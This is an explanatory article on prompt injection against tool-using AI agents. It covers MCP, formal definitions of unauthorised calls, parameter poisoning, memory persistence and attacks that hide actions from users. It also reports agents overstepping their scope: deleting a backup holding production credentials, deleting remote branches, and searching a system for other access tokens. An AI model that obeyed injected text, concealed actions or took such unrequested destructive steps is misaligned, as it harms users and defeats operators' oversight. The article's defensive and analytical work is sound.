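# Prompt injection and unauthorised tool calls by AI agents that share an execution environment

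## What are tool-using agents, and what is prompt injection?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it can only advise. Asked to arrange a meeting, it lists the steps, and the user opens the calendar and writes the invitation. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user in this arrangement as the model's hands. An AI agent does that work itself. It consists of a language model and surrounding software, called the harness, which runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model requests and gives it the results. The harness carries out these actions through tools, which might search a mailbox, edit a file, run a program or make a payment.

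Prompt injection is an attack on software built around language models. An attacker puts instructions into text the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from the developer or the user. In a plain chatbot, the result is usually a wrong or embarrassing answer, but an attack on an agent can make it send an email or delete a file.

### The agent loop

A user might ask a mail assistant to summarise the messages that arrived overnight. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows to handle a request, and a mail assistant can work in the same way. The harness first assembles the model's input, known as the prompt, from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. In OpenAI's system, each item in the starting prompt has a label for who is speaking. From highest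 to lowest priority, the labels are system, developer, user and assistant, which marks the model's own messages.

The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the model has not seen any mail yet, so it produces a call to the tool that lists messages, with last night's date as the argument. The call is only text at this point. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, the documentation for its Claude models, that the model "never runs anything on its own."

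The harness runs the call with the user's mail credentials, adds the result to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. The model may then produce calls to fetch the full text of two messages that look important, and the harness runs those and adds the results too. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. A single request can involve hundreds of calls, Bolin notes, and a coding agent's main output is often the files it changes, with the final message little more than a notice that the work is done.

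The prompt grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation gets too long and the harness replaces the history with a condensed version. An email that the assistant opened at the second step is therefore still part of its input at the tenth. By then the prompt contains text from the developer, the user and everyone who emailed the user overnight. The text from those emails is untrusted content, meaning anything an agent reads that neither its developer nor its user wrote. Nearly all of it is harmless, and the assistant needs it to do its job.

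### Tools from several suppliers

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) define a tool as an externally implemented operation that an agent can use. Its specification commonly has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which states what arguments the tool accepts. A weather tool might have a one-line description and a single required argument, the name of a city. The model picks tools by reading these specifications and does not normally see the program behind them. Dong and colleagues also distinguish between a call that fits the schema and a call that the task permits. Software can check whether a call fits the schema, but whether the task permits it depends on what the user asked for and what job the agent has. An unauthorised tool call can therefore still fit the schema.

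Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside systems. It lets one agent use tools from many suppliers without a custom connection for each. The Model Context Protocol site describes three components: hosts, servers and clients. The host is the application the user runs, and it acts as the harness. Servers are programs, on the same machine or elsewhere, that offer tools. One company's server might give access to a calendar and another's to a customer database. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server. Each client gets a list of tools from its server, and the host passes the tools' specifications to the model. When the model calls a tool, the host sends the call through the client to that tool's server.

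The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on the context and the user's request. It recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call, and the protocol does not prescribe how an application involves its user.

MCP is now widely used. When the Model Context Protocol project (2026) released the current version in July, it reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure closer to actual use, reporting a directory of more than 950 servers, which millions of people use every day through Claude.

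The design keeps suppliers apart, so a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. However, the host combines what the servers return into one context for the model. A calendar entry from one supplier's server can therefore appear in the same prompt as the specification of another supplier's tool for running code, and the model can respond to the entry by calling that tool. In a post on how servers describe their tools, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project concluded that risk is a property of the session, because users routinely combine several servers in one session. The risk of a tool that searches email, for example, depends on what else the agent can call.

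### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Suppose an attacker sends one of the overnight emails and includes a request for any AI assistant that processes the mailbox to send copies of other messages to an outside address. The harness adds this email to the prompt with the others. If the model treats the request as an instruction, it outputs a call to the tool that sends mail, and a harness with no further checks will execute that call with the user's credentials. The user may well still receive a good summary of the emails, as requested. This is called indirect prompt injection, and here the attacker only had to send an email, without any access to the assistant.

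In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. This was the first form to attract notice. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. His prompt told the model to translate a text that contained an order to write something else, and the model followed that order. It did so even after he added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. A day later the software developer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and argued that this was a security flaw and not just a curiosity. In May of that year, the company Preamble had already reported the problem to OpenAI, and a Twitter user had used the same phrase. Within days of Willison's post, people were using the technique to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot reveal its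 instructions and make absurd statements.

A user who tricks a bot into talking nonsense to them does limited harm, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker need not be the user. Once an application retrieves web pages, documents or emails, anyone who can write to those sources can put instructions into the model's input. They tried this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. When the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar read a web page, text invisible to human visitors was enough to steer it. The possible harms they described included data theft, fraud, distorted summaries and messages that spread from one user's mail assistant to the next. These demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed.

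*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect injection as content influencing an agent beyond the authority granted to that content. In the mailbox example, people who write to the user may properly affect what the summary contains, but writing to the user doesn't give them authority to operate the account.

Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though people often use the two names interchangeably. A user jailbreaks a chatbot by coaxing it into giving advice that its maker trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the target is the model's safety training. Willison (2024) objected to the confusion. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text.

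Not everyone follows this usage. The security company Pillar Security notes that two standard references, OWASP's list of risks for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. It also complains that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without saying which attacks they mean. A buyer who wants to protect a mail assistant from attacks in strangers' emails learns little from a test in which users tried to extract forbidden advice.

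### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the late 1990s. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types, such as a username, directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL code instead of a username can then change what the command does, and perhaps read or delete a whole table.

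The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database treats that text only as a value, so nothing in it can become part of the command, even if nobody recognises it as an attack.

Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query in language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, but instructions in the data field could still override the intended ones. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, written four days after he proposed the name, Willison (2022) admitted, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" By April 2023 he thought this separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

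David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database executes instructions and handles data in separate operations, but a language model has only one operation, which is to predict the next token (a small unit of text) from all the text so far. The developer's rules and the stranger's email both enter that prediction, and there is no separate place to put the email where it would be treated only as data.

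The labels in the prompt help supply the missing separation, since they mark who is speaking and developers train models to respect them. But a label is itself more input to the same prediction, and other features of the text can outweigh it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for where this happens inside models. They placed identical passages of ordinary web text under each of five speaker labels and built probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal state, to tell the labels apart. Because the passages were identical, the probes could pick up only the label. When the researchers applied this method to text whose style pointed to one speaker and whose label pointed to another, the style outweighed the label. The model internally represented the injected text as coming from the speaker it imitated and as having that speaker's privileges.

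This supports David C's view that current defences impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, though developers can make it less likely and less damaging. Even SQL injection, which has a known and complete fix, has persisted. He says those attacks peaked around 2010, long after they had become public knowledge, and in March 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA were still urging software makers to eliminate the flaw.

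### Execution environments, and how agents come to share them

An agent's execution environment is the machine, account, files, network access and credentials with which its tool calls run. How much an injected instruction can achieve depends largely on this environment. The model itself often runs elsewhere. When Codex runs on a programmer's computer, for example, it typically sends each prompt over the internet to OpenAI's servers and then carries out local calls on the programmer's machine. A simple mail assistant's execution environment may include only an access token for one mailbox. A coding agent's can include a command line and everything the user's account can reach, unless a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, limits the files, networks and programs available.

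A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers fall outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

Agents share an execution environment when they use the same parts of it, often without anyone having decided that they should. For example, if a programmer installs a second coding assistant on her laptop, both assistants run under her account, so by default both can open the same folders and use the same saved logins. A software project may also have one automated job that uses an agent to sort bug reports from the public and another that uses an agent to review proposed code. Both jobs work on the same repository, possibly with the same stored keys.

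Agents may also share an environment by design. A company might divide a task among specialist agents and put them under an orchestrator, an agent or program that decides which of them acts next. The specialists need each other's results, so the developer gives them a common folder, message history or memory. Text that one agent writes there becomes input for the others. Greshake and colleagues described this route in 2023, using the example of a model in one application writing an injection into a memory that other applications also use.

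## When is a tool call unauthorised?

A tool call that fits its schema may still be unauthorised. An agent's authority comes from the permissions the system enforces, the role the operator gives it, and the user's request. A call can comply with one of these and violate another, which makes it hard to decide whether the call was authorised.

### Permissions, role and request

Permissions are the standard that computers routinely enforce. They include the file rights of the account the agent runs under, the scope of its access tokens and the list of tools the harness offers the model. A call that exceeds them normally fails with an error. But permissions tend to be broad, because whoever sets them doesn't know in advance what users will ask for. For example, a token that lets a mail assistant send the user's replies also lets it send any other email to anyone.

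*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes giving an agent a tool from authorising a particular call with particular arguments. The paper audits the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose which tools the model gets, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, because the account number was in a valid format. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the malicious call by hand, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often models produce such calls. By design, the toolkits leave this check to whoever builds the application.

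The role comes from the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, writes its standing instructions and connects its tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats users and operators as separate layers of authority. A user may request something that the operator's policy prohibits, and an operator may connect tools that a given user has no right to use. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), a customer service agent has standing instructions never to reveal how the company calculates its prices. If a customer asks for the pricing method and the agent looks it up and sends it, its calls match the request but violate the agent's role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving such conflicts that ranks instructions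 by whether they come from OpenAI, the developer or the user.

The user's request is usually the narrowest standard for authorisation, and it changes with every task. A user who asks for a summary of last night's mail has permitted the assistant to read those messages, but not to send any. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic approval system for the company's coding agent, distinguishes actions the user authorised from actions that merely relate to the user's goal.

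Prompt injection usually produces calls that the permissions allow but that fail the other two standards. In the mailbox attack, the assistant's token allows it to send mail, so the mail server accepts the message. But the operator deployed the assistant to serve the mailbox's owner, not strangers who write to her, and she asked only for a summary. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) points out that this sort of harm doesn't require a flaw in the underlying software. The paper attributes much of it to agents that have more power than they need for their purpose, and to "ambient authority", the credentials and access that every tool call inherits from its environment whether or not the task needs them.

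### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called this pattern the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

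Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, with no way to indicate which one it was using. It should have used Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. He rejected having the compiler check for forbidden file names, because the list would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file, and some people had good reason to send output to that directory. His solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to write to the billing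 file would not have a capability for it.

Like the compiler, an agent under prompt injection has legitimate powers that the attacker lacks, and the attacker's input directs those powers at the wrong target. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. However, the compiler's customer could choose where the output went but could not make the compiler do a different job, whereas text that an agent reads can change which action it takes as well as the target.

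This difference also weakens Hardy's solution. Capabilities could confine a mail assistant to one mailbox, but an assistant that writes replies must be able to send mail, and the model that decides when to send has also read the stranger's email. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, unlike classical ones, which developers can fix.

Researchers also disagree about how broadly to apply the term. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it whenever injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for an attacker. Siu and colleagues reserve it for cases where the agent has access that the user lacks. In their example, an employee who cannot open the personnel database asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent uses its own access to answer. Hardy's incident is closer to this narrower meaning, since the person who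 named the billing file was a customer using the compiler normally. The salary example also shows that an agent can make an unauthorised call while doing exactly what its user asked.

### A formal definition

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives a definition that covers both the request and what happens during the task. A task starts with the user's request, *U*. At each step *t*, the model proposes a call, $c_t$, which consists of a tool, $\tau_t$, and its arguments, $\theta_t$. If the call runs, it returns an observation, $O_t$, which may contain untrusted content. The history before step *t*, written $X_{<t}$, contains the request, the earlier calls and their observations. The definition is then:

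$$\text{Violation}_t \triangleq \text{Execute}(c_t) \land \neg\,\text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid X_{<t})$$

The symbol $\triangleq$ means "is defined as", $\land$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". $\text{Execute}(c_t)$ is true if the call reaches the tool and runs. $\text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid X_{<t})$ is true if the user's request, together with the legitimate steps so far, authorises the call. A violation is a call that runs without that authorisation.

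A call that the model proposes and the harness blocks is not a violation, but experiments differ on whether it counts as a successful attack. Mellafe Zuvic counts any attempt at an unauthorised call, even if the call never runs, while *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* requires the call to have a real effect. The same model could therefore have a high attack success rate on the first measure and a low one on the second.

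The formula has no term for what prompted the call. The paper deals with that in a separate statement:

$$\text{Induced}(c_t, O_i) \not\Rightarrow \text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid X_{<t})$$

Agents have to act on what they read, so a call can be authorised even if an earlier observation $O_i$ led the model to propose it, but that influence does not itself authorise the call. The paper uses the term indirect prompt injection only for violations that untrusted content induced.

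Its main example is a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The model first calls a search tool. The result contains the file's identifier, which the user did not supply, and a request to send a copy of the report to an outside address. The model might then propose two more calls, one sending the report to Alice and the other sending it to the outside address. Both calls use the same tool, credentials and file identifier, and the search result influenced both.

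The call that sends the report to Alice is permitted. The user chose the action, the document and the recipient, and the search result only identified the file. In the call to the stranger, the search result also supplied the recipient, and the user's request doesn't allow for a second one. That call is a violation if the harness runs it.

The paper calls the legitimate use of the search result "runtime instantiation" and the illegitimate use "authority expansion". Untrusted content may supply the objects, identifiers and facts needed to carry out a request, but it may not add operations, targets, recipients, permissions or outside effects. This also holds over many steps, so the stranger's address does not become an authorised recipient if it turns up again later in the results of a routine search.

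The definition treats the user's request as the source of all authority and leaves out the agent's role, so the employee's request for everyone's salaries would count as permitted. A full test also has to include the operator's restrictions. No procedure can determine with certainty what a user has permitted, so SARA, the defence that the paper builds on this definition, has to estimate it and can classify an unauthorised call as permitted, or a permitted call as unauthorised.

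### Hard cases

An attacker may need no tool beyond those the task already uses. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that require an extra tool from attacks that only change the arguments of an authorised one, and considers the latter harder to defend against because taking tools away from the agent does not help. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user tells a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and an instruction on the recipe page specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. Siu and colleagues treat this as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. Yet their combined formula accepts an outside instruction whenever the resulting action serves the user's task, and they grant that this purchase does, so the formula would allow it. Checking each argument separately, as *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* does, avoids this problem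 because the user authorised the purchase but nothing in the request supports that choice of payment method.

A user may also say "do what the email says". This lets whoever wrote the email decide what the agent should do, and it becomes difficult to say what would exceed the request. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* leaves such complete delegation out of scope, as do He and colleagues, but partial delegation remains in scope. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page's author can legitimately determine which of them gets the message, but an email to Carol would still be unauthorised. Even with complete delegation, the operator's restrictions still apply, so the agent's role can rule out calls that the user's request does not prohibit.

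Vague requests are more common. Anthropic describes a user who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project). The agent began deleting branches from the remote copy of the project, though the user might have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

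*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that an agent should infer helpful steps without inventing new authority, but it is difficult to tell the two apart. OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details while carefully controlling the effects. Anthropic's approval system is stricter and treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. That rule would be too strict for choosing a search term, but it makes sense for irreversible deletions.

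Even with this rule, the system allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model checking the action identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The sample is small, but it suggests that the hard part is judging what the user agreed to.

Definitions differ on how to treat calls that only read information. The formula in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* covers any call, but the paper counts a read as a successful attack only if it causes an unauthorised outside effect. Surapani and colleagues hold that reads need authorisation too. Siu and colleagues would count it as a violation if an agent looked up someone's medical records when asked to suggest recipes.

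There is a good case for including reads in the definition. When the model runs on a provider's servers, the contents of a file leave the user's machine with the next prompt, and the model can use them in any later call. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent that hit a login error began searching the system for other access tokens. The approval system is meant to block such searches because the tokens may belong to a different task, but it lets ordinary file reads run unchecked.

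The last difficult case has no attacker. The formula doesn't require one, so an agent that oversteps on its own also commits a violation, though the violation isn't a prompt injection. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was a backup containing the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the agents deleted the backup. The researchers define an overeager action as one that goes beyond what the user explicitly or implicitly authorised and either changes something or reads from a place they had listed as sensitive.

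They then built 500 scenarios in which an agent could complete a harmless task without overstepping. In paired tests of Claude Code, they stated the task's limits in one version of the prompt and omitted them from the other. Claude Code took at least one out-of-scope action in 0.0% of runs with the limits stated and 17.1% of runs without them. A later benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found such behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across several agents and models. Both benchmarks use scenarios designed to tempt agents into overstepping, so these figures do not measure the rate in everyday work. The paired tests do show that an agent can respect a stated limit but fail to infer the same limit from the task.

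## How can text in data lead an agent to call a tool?

Text planted in data can cause a tool call only if an agent fetches it, the harness adds it to the prompt, the model responds by proposing the call the attacker wants, and the harness runs that call. A defender can intervene at any of these steps.

### From text to action

The mail assistant fetches the attacker's email with an ordinary, authorised call, because its job is to read last night's mail. It couldn't do that job if a developer kept it away from strangers' emails. A common alternative is a filter that scans incoming text for injections before the model sees it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

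The harness then adds the email to the prompt. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), only markers separate it there from the developer's and user's instructions. A developer can make the markers more prominent, but the model may still ignore them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary computers, which keep code and data in separate regions of memory and block anything in the data region from running. Most attempts to give language models a similar separation come with no proof that they work.

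Next, the model works out its response from the whole sequence. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) examined this step in small open models. In its prompts, the user either told the model to carry out a command or asked it to summarise a note containing the same command. A probe that read the model's internal state could tell the two cases apart, scoring 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when the researchers reversed the formatting cues between training and testing.

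However, this information did not immediately affect what the model did. A model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers altered Qwen's internal state at different layers, along the direction that separates instructions from data. The model never switched tools when they did this in layers 8 to 16, but it switched in 82% to 98% of cases when they did it in layers 18 to 22. A model can therefore represent a command as data in layers where that representation has little influence on its next action.

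This need not conflict with the finding in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models mistake injected text for the user's. The user's own sentence in Yu and colleagues' prompts made clear what to do with the command, whereas an attacker's text can contain misleading cues about who wrote it. Developers can train models to resist those cues, and a later section covers the results.

Finally, the harness runs the proposed call with the agent's own credentials. It could first check the call against a policy or ask the user, and narrower credentials could make the call fail. OpenAI says an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. ChatGPT has a check on one such sink. It detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something learned in the conversation, then either shows the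 user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

Blocking one call leaves the email in the prompt, where it can influence the model again at the next step. This may help explain another result from Yu and colleagues. In longer tasks, correcting the model's internal state at a single position became less effective in the later layers, but repeated corrections reduced successful attacks.

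### Why models follow the text

Developers train language models to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is much of what makes the models useful. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the models will follow any instructions that reach them, whoever wrote them.

The labels in the prompt are only one influence on which instruction a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) shows this with conflicts between harmless instructions. In one trial, the operator's policy, the project's configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different naming style for data fields, and Qwen3-8B used the one from the tool result.

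Across 14 open-weight models and almost 1.9 million replies, the order of instructions strongly affected which ones the models followed. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. Placing the operator's policy in the system message, the official channel for it, gave little protection. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, every model tested followed the policy less often when it was in a system message at the start than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. OpenAI's gpt-oss models still followed the operator in most conflicts when they acted, while the Qwen models mostly followed whatever came later. None of these conflicts was an attack, but they show that whether a model follows an instruction depends only partly on the instruction's source.

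*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* connects this weakness to hijacking. The researchers tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a file, and used their probes to measure how strongly the model represented each request as coming from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

A model that ignored every instruction in a tool result would resist these attacks but fail at many ordinary tasks. For example, a website may require a code from the user's inbox before it changes a password, and the agent has to follow that instruction to finish the task. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found that some models trained to resist injection stop at such a step. In their example, the original model retrieved the code and changed the password, while the defended model asked the user for the code, although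 it had been told to complete the task without further help. The researchers suggest that the training strongly discourages models from following injected instructions but does little to encourage them to follow legitimate ones from the same source.

Attackers can make a harmful request look like part of the agent's job. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), researchers put instructions that would leak private data into plausible documentation. Four models tried to follow the instructions at rates of 46% to 79% in a simulation, which did not measure whether any data got out. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through believable stories. One 2025 attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI, looked like a routine work email. It succeeded in half of the tests with one particular user request.

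### Three effects on tool use

Dong and colleagues list three ways an injected instruction can affect an agent's tool use. The model may choose a different tool, supply different arguments, or interpret the result of an earlier call differently.

The mailbox attack is an example of the first effect, since summarising messages does not require the tool that sends mail. *CounterSteer* (2026) ranks this kind of hijacking as the most severe outcome in its evaluation. It is also the easiest outcome to notice, because the agent makes a call that the task does not need.

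When injected text changes only the arguments of a tool call, there is no extra call to notice. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call this parameter poisoning. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier whose account number is in a protected record. Text elsewhere in the agent's input gives a different number, and the model uses that one in the transfer. The agent still looks up the details and makes a payment, as the user expected, and the record is unchanged.

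The researchers built 144 pairs of test cases. Both cases in a pair had the same user task, but only one included the attacker's text. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's value appeared in a tool call that ran. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 93.06% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% of the time against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Such attacks are hard to detect because agents also take legitimate values from what they read, like the file identifier in the earlier quarterly report example.

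Changed arguments can also leak information. Dong and colleagues gave models a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, along with a policy on which details they could pass to a tool. An untrusted memo presented the protected details as necessary for the task. In 40 of 90 sessions where the policy restricted the data, the models included protected details in the proposed call. The researchers captured the calls without running them, so the result measures attempted leaks. The models were allowed to read the data and were using the expected tool, so a permission check on either would have allowed the call.

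The third effect works through the agent's judgement. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of a shopping agent that reads manipulated product reviews, overestimates a product's quality and makes a poor purchase. They state the property that such an attack violates as follows:

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

In the equation, *q* is the user's request, *d* is the data the agent has to read, and *J* is the decision it reaches. $\delta$ is added text that should make no difference to the correct answer, such as boasts in a product description, and $d \oplus \delta$ is the data with that text added. The equation requires the agent to reach the same decision with or without $\delta$. It may be hard to agree on which text is irrelevant, since a review, for example, is supposed to influence a purchase.

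Text added to the data can lead to a bad tool call even if it contains no instruction, although such text falls outside the usual definition of prompt injection. Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore leave some of the problem unsolved, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes.

### Where injected text arrives

Tool results are the most familiar route for an attacker's text to reach an agent. Many trustworthy services have fields that strangers can fill in, such as product reviews, payment notes and comments on a software project, so an attacker can insert text without controlling the whole web page or database. For example, a bank's own tool can return an accurate account balance next to a payment note written by an attacker.

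Tool descriptions reach the model earlier, when the harness assembles the prompt. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) changed one part of a tool's specification at a time and found that even the parameters can affect whether a model picks the tool. A tool's supplier can therefore influence an agent's choices before the agent fetches any data.

Malicious instructions can also reach an agent through a skill, which is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular kind of job. The skill's author can include them, but a skill written in good faith may also tell the agent to fetch material that someone else controls. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Those skills had 6.7 million installations.

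Coding agents also read project instructions, files that tell them how to work on a particular codebase. Programmers share these files publicly, and *Beyond the Payload* (2026) collected 480 of them from GitHub. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports that such files enter the model's input alongside the system prompt and the user's request. It considers an attacker who publishes an altered version of a harmless file, so that agents using it add the attacker's software package to the code they write. The model has good reason to follow project instructions, since they are written for it to follow, and the programmer who adopted the file may never have read it closely.

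Text that influences an agent can also come from companies whose products it compares. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* tested a provider that controlled only the content about its own product and could not see the user's data or change the product's listed facts. The provider's text directed an assistant built on GPT-5 to favour the product, connect it to what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. Six models each played the user in three agent environments, and the simulated users chose the product more often in all 18 combinations. The average increases in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. Real people might respond differently. This attack gets the user to authorise the action, so a system that only asks for the user's approval would not stop it.

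### How stored text acts in a later session

Many agents keep a memory of preferences and working rules so that users don't have to repeat them. If an agent saves an injected instruction there, deleting the original email doesn't remove it. In an example from *MemoryDojo* (2026), an agent stores an instruction about invoices as the user's preference and then applies it to every future invoice. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store made-up facts about the user, which could influence the assistants' later behaviour.

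*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages by which injected text can affect a later session. The text enters the agent's input, the agent saves it, a later session loads it, and it changes what the agent does. The saved version may be a summary that shares few words with the original. It may be stored in a file or an application's database instead of the agent's memory. Some systems load stored text at the start of every session, while others retrieve it only when it seems relevant or when the agent opens the file.

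The researchers tested five models on 486 cases involving shopping, travel and finance. After the agent received the attacker's request, they discarded the conversation and started a new session with a harmless request. On average, agents had saved the attacker's content in 77.4% of cases. The new session loaded it in 86.3% of those cases, and once loaded, it changed the outcome 64.6% of the time. Overall, 41.9% of attacks succeeded. Attacks that planted false facts succeeded more often (73.6%) than those that tried to change the agent's actions (35.5%) or preferences (6.8%).

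Models failed at different stages. Llama-3.1-8B saved the content in at least 85% of cases in each domain but, after loading it, acted on it less than 40% of the time. GLM-5.1 saved it much less often but usually acted on it once it was loaded. A defender could refuse to save rules from untrusted sources, record where each memory came from, or stop later sessions from treating stored notes as instructions. A test that covers only one session would miss these failures because the harm occurs in a later session.

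### Why the user may see no sign of an attack

A hijacked agent can finish the user's task without mentioning the extra action it took. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that checks a mailbox for urgent messages. A marketing email containing an injection makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise sensible summary, so the user misses the deadline.

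The example comes from a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and a check found no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Because attackers were trying to conceal the action, the results don't show how often a hijacked agent would leave it out of its reply without such an attempt.

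In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied injected text that set a rule for later work. In one case, a note told an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. In a new session, after the note had been removed, the agent still produced a complete summary with the wrong recipient. Averaged over four combinations of agent and model, 55.71% of the later tasks produced complete work that followed the attacker's choice and showed no visible anomaly, such as looping or contradiction. This figure includes only cases where the agent had already saved the rule, and the earlier task had explicitly asked it to adopt a working convention.

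Models also rarely mention that their instructions conflict. In a keyword search by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the conflict.

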